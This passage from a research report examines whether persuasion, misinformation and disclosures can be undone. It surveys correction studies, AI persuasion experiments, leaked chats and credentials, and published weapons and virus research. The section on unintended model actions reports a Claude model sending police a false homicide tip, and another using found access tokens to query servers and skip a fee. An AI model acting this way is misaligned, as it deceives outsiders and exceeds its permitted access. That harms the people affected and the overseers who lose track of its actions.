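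Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, found a much smaller remaining influence. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, the correlation was 0.05, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the experimenters asked people to believe. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 results and found that corrections had a larger effect on falsehoods that researchers had made up (a correlation of 0.48) than on falsehoods from the real world (0.14). People usually have no earlier opinion about a made-up story, so their beliefs about it are probably easy to change in both directions. Corrections also had more effect on falsehoods about health (0.27) than on those about marketing (0.18) or politics (0.15). A customer whom an assistant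 has talked into a payment plan seems closest to the marketing case. Warning people in advance had less effect (0.16) than rebutting the falsehood afterwards (0.38).

Some of the pessimism about corrections comes from papers that misread a 2023 meta-analysis of science misinformation, by Chan and Albarracin, as showing that corrections don't work. The meta-analysis combined two effects into one score, counting correction as positive and persistence of the misinformation as negative. The average was 0.19 standard deviations, not reliably different from zero. A score of zero means that corrections removed about as much of the false belief as they left behind. The correction effect alone was 0.39 standard deviations.

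Chan and Albarracin also found signs that experiments in which the correction failed are missing from the published work on correction, and that experiments in which little misinformation persisted are missing from the work on persistence. If so, the published results overstate both how far people's beliefs recover after a correction and how much misinformation remains.

For a designer, knowing when corrections work may be more useful than knowing the averages. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood and fitted the audience's worldview. They worked worse when the original source seemed credible, when people had heard the falsehood several times, or when time had passed before the correction. An assistant that misleads a customer can correct itself, which helps, but the customer presumably found it credible, and it may not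 discover its mistake for weeks. *Debunking* adds that misinformation persisted more when people came up with their own reasons for believing it. People have plenty of opportunity to do that in a conversation with a chatbot.

### Planting a belief and removing it again

Most of these experiments used written messages. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used conversations with AI systems in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and measured persuasion and correction in the same people. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and people rated the theory again. Those who had heard the case for it then learned that the model had misled them, talked to a second copy of the model that rebutted the first copy's false claims, and gave a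 final rating.

| Experiment | After the AI argued for the theory | After the correction | After the AI argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,092 people, GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| 814 people, standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

All the numbers are average changes from the starting rating, which was about 55 in the first experiment. The corrections lowered belief by more than the model had raised it. In a later experiment with 1,272 people, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and corrections again reversed the effect. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor.

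Compared with what people believed before, this is slightly more than full recovery, but it looks less complete compared with what an informed person would believe. A fact-checking system rated 91 percent of the theories false, so the people who heard only the case against them are a reasonable stand-in for people who got good information from the start. They ended 12 or 13 points below their starting rating, while the people whom the AI first misled and then corrected ended only 3 to 6 points below theirs, a gap of 6 to 10 points. The comparison isn't clean, because the second conversation rebutted particular claims and may not have made the full case against the theory. Still, it suggests that a person can return to their earlier belief and remain worse informed than if they had got good information from the start.

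People's final ratings may also have been insincere. Someone who has just learned that a machine fooled them may report less belief than they feel, to avoid looking gullible. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that participants in online experiments rarely adjust their answers to suit the researchers, but this evidence doesn't quite address embarrassment.

Rebutting false claims also does little to correct beliefs that rest on true ones. In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its case for the theory still raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third as much as the unrestricted model's. Some of this effect came from true facts that the model had selected or placed side by side to suggest something false. Across the three experiments, belief rose by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate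 claims. To correct beliefs formed this way, a system would have to supply the context that the first conversation left out.

A world model that tracks only belief in the chosen theory would also miss some side effects. People's trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI misled them, compared with 0.37 after it argued against the theory. They gave these ratings before they learned of the deception. Their belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned rose too, although Costello and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

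Outside the laboratory, a correction usually has to address a belief that the person picked up elsewhere. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) studies such beliefs in Americans who held conspiratorial views about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people), recruited in the days after each event. A conversation with a language model reduced those beliefs more than an irrelevant conversation or a fact sheet did. One to two months later, some analyses found lower belief in other conspiracy theories and some did not, so the evidence for a lasting change is only suggestive.

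### How fast persuasion fades

People also drift back toward their earlier views without any correction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults talk to language models about political issues for an average of nine minutes. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their views remained.

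*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people, about 70 percent of the participants, rated the same policies again. The AI systems had originally moved these people's opinions by 12.9 points out of 100, relative to people who had chatted about something neutral. By the follow-up, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

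These figures are relative to the comparison group, so they estimate how far people's views still are from what they would have been without the persuasion.

The figures also suggest that persuasion doesn't fade at a constant rate. If 39 percent of an effect remains after one month and the same fraction survives every later month, less than a hundredth of 1 percent remains after ten. The 2026 experiments found about 14 percent. A better description has one part that fades quickly and another that stays:

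$$r(t) = c + (1-c)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $r(t)$ is the share of the effect left after time $t$, $c$ is the lasting share and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the rest fades. Setting $c$ to 0.14 and letting the rest halve every two to three weeks fits both results. This is only an illustration, because two points from different experiments fit many curves, and the confidence interval allows anything from about 3 to 26 percent at the follow-up. It does mean that a modeller who measured persuasion after a day and after a month, and then extended the curve, could wrongly conclude that nothing would be left by the end of the year.

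People may act before the effect fades. In another experiment with 2,888 people, the 2026 team gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more on average than those who had a neutral conversation. When the researchers offered a new pound about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect, but the charity already had the first donations.

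Designers also cannot count on people to notice that they need correcting. In the 2026 team's policy conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

Covert persuasion is even harder to notice, but it seems to be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation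 moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

These figures measure how far opinion moved, but they don't show how much of the change was later reversed. There is probably less to undo outside the experiments, because people rarely choose to sit through a conversation designed to change their mind. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Still, a shift of one percentage point among ten million chatbot users would be 100,000 people, none of whom would know to ask for a correction.

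### Breaking trust and rebuilding it

In Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow's *Promises and lies* (2006), bad behaviour did lasting damage to trust when it came with a lie, and the same behaviour did almost none without one. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with an anonymous partner. In each round a participant received 6 dollars and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to 18 dollars, and the partner decided how much to give back.

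The partner was really a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and 9 dollars in every later round. Half the participants received a false promise before each of the first two rounds. The second promise read, "Let's cooperate. I'll really return $12 this time." Before the third round, some participants received a promise to return 9 dollars in every round, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table gives the share who passed the money, calculated from the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report for five of the eight groups.

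| What the partner wrote | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 3–6 | Long run (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 57% | 89% |
| No lies, then a promise | 50% | 86% | 90% |
| Lies, then nothing | 71% | 36% | 52% |
| Lies, then a promise | 65% | 47% | 60% |
| Lies, then a promise and an apology | 69% | 50% | 73% |

When the partner hadn't lied, decent behaviour was enough to restore trust. A promise made people trust the partner sooner, raising the share who passed in round 3 by 58 percentage points, but made no difference in the long run. When the partner had lied, the same promise raised that share by only about 7 points. The apology had no significant effect. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest this may be because it offered no explanation or compensation and didn't mention the lies.

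They conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. The evidence for "never" is weaker than it sounds, because they observed only a few rounds of good behaviour and estimated the long run by extending a fitted curve. The estimated long-run loss from lying is 37 percentage points with a standard error of 17, so the true loss could be quite small. The damage within the experiment is much clearer, as by round 6 lying had reduced the share who passed by 36 points, with a standard error of 7.

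In every group, the partner paid nothing twice, then 9 dollars five times. A model that recorded only these payments would therefore put a participant who had read two lies in the same state as one who had read none, the same error as in the mailbox model. The trust model that Chen and colleagues fitted for their robot represents failures but not lies, and a model for an AI assistant would need both.

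The participants who went on keeping their money weren't necessarily making a mistake, since they had learned that they couldn't trust what their partner said. For a company whose assistant has leaked the customer file, the result suggests that a false denial may do lasting harm where the leak alone might not. Applying the result to an AI system is still a guess, because the participants believed their partners were human.

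The experiment also made trust easier to recover than it often is. Participants learned what the partner would have given back even in rounds when they had kept the money, so they always saw the good behaviour. Real customers who stop trusting an assistant usually stop using it, so they don't see it improve. The partner was also a stranger, and Schweitzer and colleagues expect betrayal to do more damage in an established relationship.

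### Turning the results into a model of response

A simple equation can combine these results and show which parts nobody has measured. Let $e_i(t)$ be how far person $i$'s belief is from the reference at time $t$, when a message came at time 0 and a correction at time $t_c$:

$$e_i(t) = k_i\,\big[\,m\,r_m(t) - w_i\,g\,r_g(t-t_c)\,\big]$$

Here $m$ and $g$ are the average immediate effects of the message and the correction, and $r_m$ and $r_g$ are the shares of each that remain over time. The number $k_i$ describes how easily the person's beliefs change in general, and $w_i$ describes how much weight they give corrections in particular. The equation assumes that the two effects add up, which is probably too simple.

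Costello and colleagues' first experiment gives $m = 13.6$ and $g = 19.2$. The meta-analyses that found larger residues suggest that corrections are less effective. If a third to a half of a message's effect survives, the correction undoes only half to two-thirds of it, so the earlier example of a customer who gives corrections half weight is at the pessimistic end of that range. The results of Hackenburg's two teams give rough values for $r_m$.

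The most important missing quantity is $r_g$, because a correction can fade too. Costello and colleagues took their last measurement right after the correction, and the follow-ups months later tracked only persuasion that nobody had corrected. If 40 percent of the original persuasion but only 20 percent of the correction remained after a month, belief in the first experiment would be $0.4 \times 13.6 - 0.2 \times 19.2 = 1.6$ points above its starting level, although it was 5.8 points below that level right after the correction. With these effect sizes, belief ends up above its starting level whenever the share of the correction that remains is less than about 71 percent of the share of the persuasion that remains. In that case, a verifier that relied on the rating taken right after the correction would certify a recovery that later reversed.

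People differ a good deal in $k_i$. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated the gap between a person's rating of a theory after hearing the case for it and their rating after hearing the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of people hardest to move and 39.1 for the quarter easiest to move. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI and more educated people moved less. Age and political identity made no reliable difference. *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) describes earlier research on age and corrections as inconclusive.

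Variation in $k_i$ alone is less of a problem than it seems. If someone is as easily corrected as persuaded, a correction of the right size returns them to the reference whatever their $k_i$. It is more dangerous to leave out of the model people who accept the message but discount the correction, and we can't tell from these experiments how many there are. Each person heard either the case for a theory or the case against it first, so the estimates compare similar people rather than one person's responses to both. A cautious designer would therefore let $w_i$ vary widely in the set $U$ of possible responses.

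### Two readings of the same results

These experiments suggest that beliefs mostly recover. Detailed corrections reversed what AI systems had just persuaded people of, about 86 percent of a strong persuasive effect disappeared within months, and trust returned after two rounds of bad behaviour once the partner behaved well. Covert persuasion had almost no effect on people.

One can also conclude that some of the effect usually remains. The meta-analyses disagree about how much, but every one that measured persistence found some. The AI's effect on political opinions was still detectable after most of a year, and trust was still much lower at the end of the game when the bad behaviour had been accompanied by lies.

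The readings conflict less once a specification states its tolerance and deadline. With a deadline of ten months, the average opinion in the 2026 follow-up counts as recovered if the tolerance is 5 points, but not if it is 1 point. A shift of 2 points hardly matters for one customer deciding about a payment plan, but the same shift across all voters could decide a national vote. A system that talks to millions of people therefore needs a tighter tolerance than one that advises a few.

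The deadline is usually the harder condition to meet because, without correction, most of the recovery comes after the person has had time to act. This favours correcting people quickly, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that quick corrections also work best.

### How far the results carry over

Low stakes are a limitation of almost all of these experiments. The participants risked a £1 bonus or 6 dollars, or rated policies and theories that had little effect on their own lives. People may hold on more firmly to beliefs they care about, and so be harder to persuade and perhaps harder to correct afterwards. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a news report on experiments with voters, gives some support to the idea that they are harder to persuade. A conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, roughly a third of the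 immediate effect on policy opinions in the 2026 experiments. The policy conversations were also more than twice as long, so stakes don't explain all of the difference.

The people in these experiments had also agreed to take part, usually for pay. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies haven't translated into persuasion in the real world. If that is right, the experiments overstate how much persuasion there will be to undo. They may also overstate how well corrections work, because participants in a paid study had to read them, while a customer can ignore a correction as easily as an advertisement.

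Most of the measurements are self-reports, which don't always match what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, and that these can be uncorrelated with effects on attitudes. Costello and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to write a social media post about their chosen theory. Hearing the case for a theory raised belief about as much as hearing the case against it lowered belief, but it had much less effect on what people said they would post. This is a practical reason for a specification to cover behaviour as well as stated belief.

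The Schweitzer experiment is stronger on this point because participants made a real decision about whether to pass the money, and their choices agreed closely with their own ratings of trust. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever passed the money when their stated trust was lower than on an occasion when they had kept it.

Finally, nearly all the figures are averages over groups. A remaining effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone was still about 2 points away from their original belief, or that 95 percent of people returned completely and the other 5 percent stayed 38 points away. The first case would meet almost any tolerance, but the second would fail the recoverability condition for one person in twenty.

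## Records of leaks and of published hazardous knowledge

Experimenters can ask people what they believe before and after a message, but nobody asks strangers what they know before a real leak, so records of leaks are cruder. They show who could have seen the information, what someone did to take it back, and which copies survived. The cases can be compared by who learned what, what people did to reverse it, what that restored, and which kind of specification would have flagged the disclosure in advance.

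### Shared conversations and the copies that outlived them

ChatGPT users can turn a conversation into a web page and share the link. In 2025 they could also tick a box that let search engines list the page. According to The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025), thousands of people ticked it without appreciating the consequences. One researcher copied nearly 100,000 conversations that Google had indexed. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes both harmless requests, such as drafts of LinkedIn posts, and sensitive ones, such as discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems.

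OpenAI withdrew the option to make ChatGPT conversations discoverable on Google, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). It also had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index. But the newsletter Digital Digging found about 110,000 still saved in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages (*ChatGPT Confessions gone?*, 2025, reproduced by the AI Incident Database). Mark Graham, who runs the archive's Wayback Machine, told the newsletter that OpenAI hadn't asked for their removal and that the archive would probably remove them if asked.

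The archive eventually removed its copies, but other people had copied them by then. Hakan, in *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, describes writing a program that listed 101,464 archived pages and downloaded more than 10,000 of them over three days. When he tried to download the rest a few days later, every request failed because the archive had taken the conversations down, but he still had the pages he had already downloaded.

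A research dataset has lasted longer. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, used the Internet Archive to find links to shared conversations and published a collection that includes 102,740 from ChatGPT. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and released the data for research use only. On August 1, 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the option, researchers could still download a version with 94,086 ChatGPT conversations, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). Users did create and share the links voluntarily, as Yan and colleagues say, but someone who sends a link to a colleague has hardly agreed to be in a public dataset. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, because Digital Digging found a conversation critical of an authoritarian government that someone could have traced to its writer from the context.

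The removals made people who had never seen a conversation much less likely to come across it, so the number who knew its contents probably grew more slowly. They did not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read or copied it. Deleting the emailed customer file likewise prevents disclosure only if the outsider has not yet opened it, but here the readers arrived one at a time and nobody knows how many there were.

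A rule that treated every release as public would have flagged the problem when a user pressed the button. A rule that modelled only the intended reader would have missed it, because the problem came from automatic programs that save whatever pages they can reach. A list of secrets wouldn't have worked well either, since OpenAI couldn't know in advance which sentences each user would regret sharing.

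Other companies repeated the mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had also become public, and that Grok's share function gave no warning that this could happen. In July 2026, conversations with Anthropic's Claude turned up in Google's results, and Fortune (2026) found that many of the exposed links still worked for anyone who already had them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026) that nobody could guess the links, and that shared content "may be archived by third-party services". Both statements can be true, because a page with an unguessable link can still be archived once someone posts the link publicly.

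### Passwords and keys in public code

Leaked credentials should be the easiest disclosure to reverse, because the owner can replace them. Programmers often write passwords or access keys into their code and then publish the code by accident. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 28.65 million new ones in public code on GitHub during 2025.

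Deleting a leaked credential from the code doesn't help much, since the earlier version normally stays in the project's history and in other people's copies. The owner has to revoke the credential, and most owners don't. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the credentials the company had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 percent in January 2026. The figures for later years are worse.

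| Year of exposure | Revoked | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36% | 64% |
| 2023 | 34% | 66% |
| 2024 | 30% | 70% |
| 2025 | 23% | 77% |

If owners don't revoke a credential early, they seem unlikely to revoke it later. About a quarter of the 2025 credentials had stopped working within roughly a year, while the share of the 2022 credentials that still worked fell by only about six percentage points during 2025. The comparison is between different sets of credentials, so it only suggests a pattern. GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams' fear that changing a credential will cause an outage in running software that depends on it.

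The company has an interest in making the problem look bad. Its figures also cover only credentials that a program can test automatically, and it reports that 46 percent of critical credentials can't be tested this way. An old key that still works may open nothing of value. Even so, the figures are a reason for caution about specifications that require revocation within a time limit. If the limit were one year, roughly three quarters of the credentials exposed in 2025 would probably miss it, although their owners could have revoked them in time. A world model that assumes someone will promptly replace a leaked password is usually wrong about passwords leaked in public code.

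### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The form submission is the most interesting for irreversibility because its only effect was on what somebody might come to believe.

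Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms.

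That list covers accounts, money and data but not what a reader would conclude from a message, so the model could satisfy every item while telling investigators something false. The mailbox model has a similar omission, but here the omission is in plain English instructions.

As far as anyone knows, the tip deceived nobody, so there was no false belief to correct. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. The physical record was easy to find and label.

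The model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police say they were told on October 7 (Anthropic says October 8). By the police's date, the warning took 81 days, and nobody at the company knew about the tip for the first 72. Nobody could have met a requirement to warn within a week of the event, so a specification with such a requirement must also require detecting the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and their trust in the company has presumably suffered, with good reason.

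A rule that treats every message to an outsider as irreversible, like the strictest class in Waghmare and Sufi's scale, would have made the model stop and ask a person. A limit on the probability of harm might not have, because most such tips would probably lead to no action. Nobody has also measured the small chance that one sends detectives after an innocent person.

In two of the other cases, the AI system itself was the observer. Claude Mythos 5 read the settings file of a local government's online map, found working access tokens in it and used them to query the server directly. It also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search a database without paying the fee. The agencies can revoke the tokens, but any data the model retrieved may remain in Anthropic's transcripts. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, none of the cases involved customer data.

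### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions that AI agents took through the company's public API and had Claude classify each one. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of all the sampled actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

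The 0.8 percent amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. It is a share of single steps, and an agent may take dozens of them on a task. If each step had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-step tasks would include at least one irreversible step. Real irreversible steps probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share of tasks is likely to be lower. The sample also leans towards programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions. Most programming steps change files that the agent can restore.

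Several other things could change the figure. Anthropic couldn't read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so it relied on its own model's classifications, which it checked against internal data where it could. Some of the actions may have been simulations. The analysis also looked at each action in isolation, so it could miss a leak made up of two messages that are harmless separately. Waghmare and Sufi classed about a fifth of the tools they graded as irreversible, which is consistent with the lower figure because agents call some tools far more often than others. The study dates from early 2026, and agents have taken on a wider range of work since.

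### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its writer, the journalist Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents. He had read open literature, visited weapons plants and interviewed people. A copy of the draft reached the Department of Energy, which considered some of its contents secret under the Atomic Energy Act. That law treats certain facts about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them.

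The magazine argued that Morland had worked from public material, that a foreign government could do the same, and that citizens can't debate nuclear policy if they aren't allowed to know how the weapons programme operates. The government replied that some of the article's ideas weren't public, and that even public facts can become dangerous when somebody collects and explains them.

Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article wasn't a set of building instructions, but thought it could help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner. He ordered a delay mainly because wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is an argument from irreversibility, because a court can lift a ban on printing but can't make readers forget what they have read.

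The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher working for the defence found weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in the subject, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

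The court delayed publication of one account of the idea but did not restore its secrecy. The lawsuit may even have spread the idea, because readers could infer from it that the government considered Morland's account close enough to the truth to suppress. Bostrom's observation about concealment describes this effect.

Some of the specifications handle this case poorly. Information-flow labels would have allowed the article if all of Morland's sources were public. The rule that treats every release as public would count the article as disclosing nothing new if it did follow from public facts. The government argued that drawing the conclusions was hard work and that Morland had done it for others. To capture this, a world model would have to represent how much effort an inference takes, as well as whether it is possible. It would need to do the same for an AI system that summarises scattered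 papers for anyone who asks.

### The H5N1 papers

Scientists faced a similar dispute in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of people in flu experiments. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, although it rarely passed between people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

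In December 2011 a US government advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the journals print the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Supporters argued that a release or an accident could start a pandemic, that few laboratories had a practical use for the details, and that nobody could withdraw them once they were published. Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and that the findings would show governments that the threat was real. They also pointed out that many people already knew the results. Fouchier had spoken about them at a conference in September, and editors, reviewers and board members had read the manuscripts.

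The proposal to share the details only with scientists who needed them failed because no system existed for deciding who qualified or for keeping the information among them. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board then reviewed the revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died in Fouchier's experiments. In March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted about a year.

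The board's first proposal would have withheld the data but released the idea. Newspapers reported in December 2011 that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals and that two laboratories had made it so with a modest number of changes. The idea and attention hazards, in Bostrom's terms, had therefore materialised before the argument about the data began. To prevent the data, idea and attention hazards together, a specification would have had to act before the experiments, or at least before the conference. None of the specifications that act on messages applies that early. A limit on the probability of harm could, if its world model included the decision to do the research, but the two sides disagreed about the probabilities that such a limit requires.

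Nobody is known to have misused either the papers or Morland's article. If each year carries the same chance of misuse and everybody would notice it, fourteen years without misuse is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly chance of up to about 19 percent for the H5N1 papers. For the bomb article, after 47 years, the limit is about 6 percent. Both limits are far above what anyone would accept for a disaster on that scale, so the absence of known misuse can't show whether publication was safe or dangerous.

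### Knowledge that people lose

One reason for the lack of misuse may be that a written account isn't enough. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this in their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people carry in their judgement and habits and have never put into words or diagrams. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out.

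They also looked at how other countries got the bomb. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed account of the American plutonium design, and British scientists had worked on the original project. Yet the Soviet programme took about four years after the war and the British one more than five, while the Americans had needed about three. If building a bomb took only explicit information, one would expect copying to be quicker than inventing. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and nobody trained successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be *uninvented*. Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the work of inventing them.

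In the 2000s, for example, the US nuclear weapons laboratories needed to make a classified material, known as Fogbank, to refurbish an old warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the laboratories had kept few records of how it was made in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment by about a year, even though the laboratories had a large budget, the original product and a strong reason to succeed.

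There are good replies to this argument. Countries differ in wealth and industry, and much of the time in any first bomb programme goes into producing the nuclear material, so slow progress may reflect a shortage of factories rather than know-how. Designing a weapon on paper may also be easier than the interviews suggest. In a 1960s experiment at the Livermore laboratory, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used only open literature to produce a design that the laboratory considered credible. The laboratories that lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank also recovered it within a few years, helped by the certainty that it could be done.

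The evidence from biology is also mixed. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and published literature in the 1990s, yet failed to make a working biological weapon. But AI systems may now supply some of the knowledge that people used to need a mentor to learn. *Virology Capabilities Test*, a 2025 benchmark by Götting and colleagues, consists of practical questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, now an old model, scored 44 percent. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, so the test doesn't show how much a novice would gain. The results do suggest that more tacit knowledge can be written down than one would have guessed.

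A world model should therefore represent knowing a fact and being able to use it as separate parts of the state. Perfect recall is a reasonable assumption for the fact, but the ability can decay over a decade or two if nobody practises. The ability is the only part of a published hazard that returns towards its earlier level without anyone revoking anything. This decay is a poor basis for a guarantee, because it depends on everyone stopping practice, it is slower than any time limit a designer would set for an AI system, and a good enough teacher could reverse it quickly. If AI systems are such teachers, an assistant that answers a practical question may do more damage than one that repeats a published fact, though a list of secret facts would not reliably flag either.

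### Repair before disclosure

Software flaws are the clearest case in which people plan for a disclosure to lose its force. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a repair is available or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of this kind, gives vendors 90 days. Where a leaked password has to become useless soon *after* it gets out, this practice requires the dangerous information to become useless first:

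$$\Box\big(\mathrm{published}(c) \to \mathrm{useless}(c)\big)$$

The deadline is an exception to the formula. Without one, a vendor could postpone the repair indefinitely, and users would not know about a flaw that criminals may already have found.

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Many vendors prepared repairs in secret and released them together on July 8. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference in August. On July 21 one of them published a good guess, and a security company that knew the answer then posted an explanation by mistake. The company took its post down quickly, but others had already copied it.

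The secret lasted 13 days after the repair, less than half as long as Kaminsky had wanted. Nobody made the information secret again, but every network that had installed the repair before the leak was protected. An expert who knows a repair exists can often work out what it repairs. Opacity would predict this, because the repair is itself an observation.

In the formula, "useless" also depends on who has installed the repair. Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. A month later, a group that had obtained hacking tools from the US National Security Agency published one that exploited the flaw, and in May the WannaCry program used it to infect more than 200,000 computers. Computers without the repair were as vulnerable to the tool as if Microsoft had done nothing.

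Anthropic applied the same idea to an AI model in April 2026. Citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. This restriction is easier to maintain than one on a text, because the model runs on servers Anthropic controls and the company can cut off a user at any time. However, a user who has already learned of a flaw from the model still knows it.

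The delay is only useful if the repairs arrive before somebody else has a similar model. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that is about right, defenders had a few months. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Judging whether the delay worked would require a count of the flaws that organisations repaired in the meantime because of the programme, and no public count exists.

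### What the records leave out

A single case is enough to show that a method of undoing a disclosure can fail. The archived conversations show that removing pages from a search engine doesn't remove the copies, and the credentials show that people don't always revoke access when they can.

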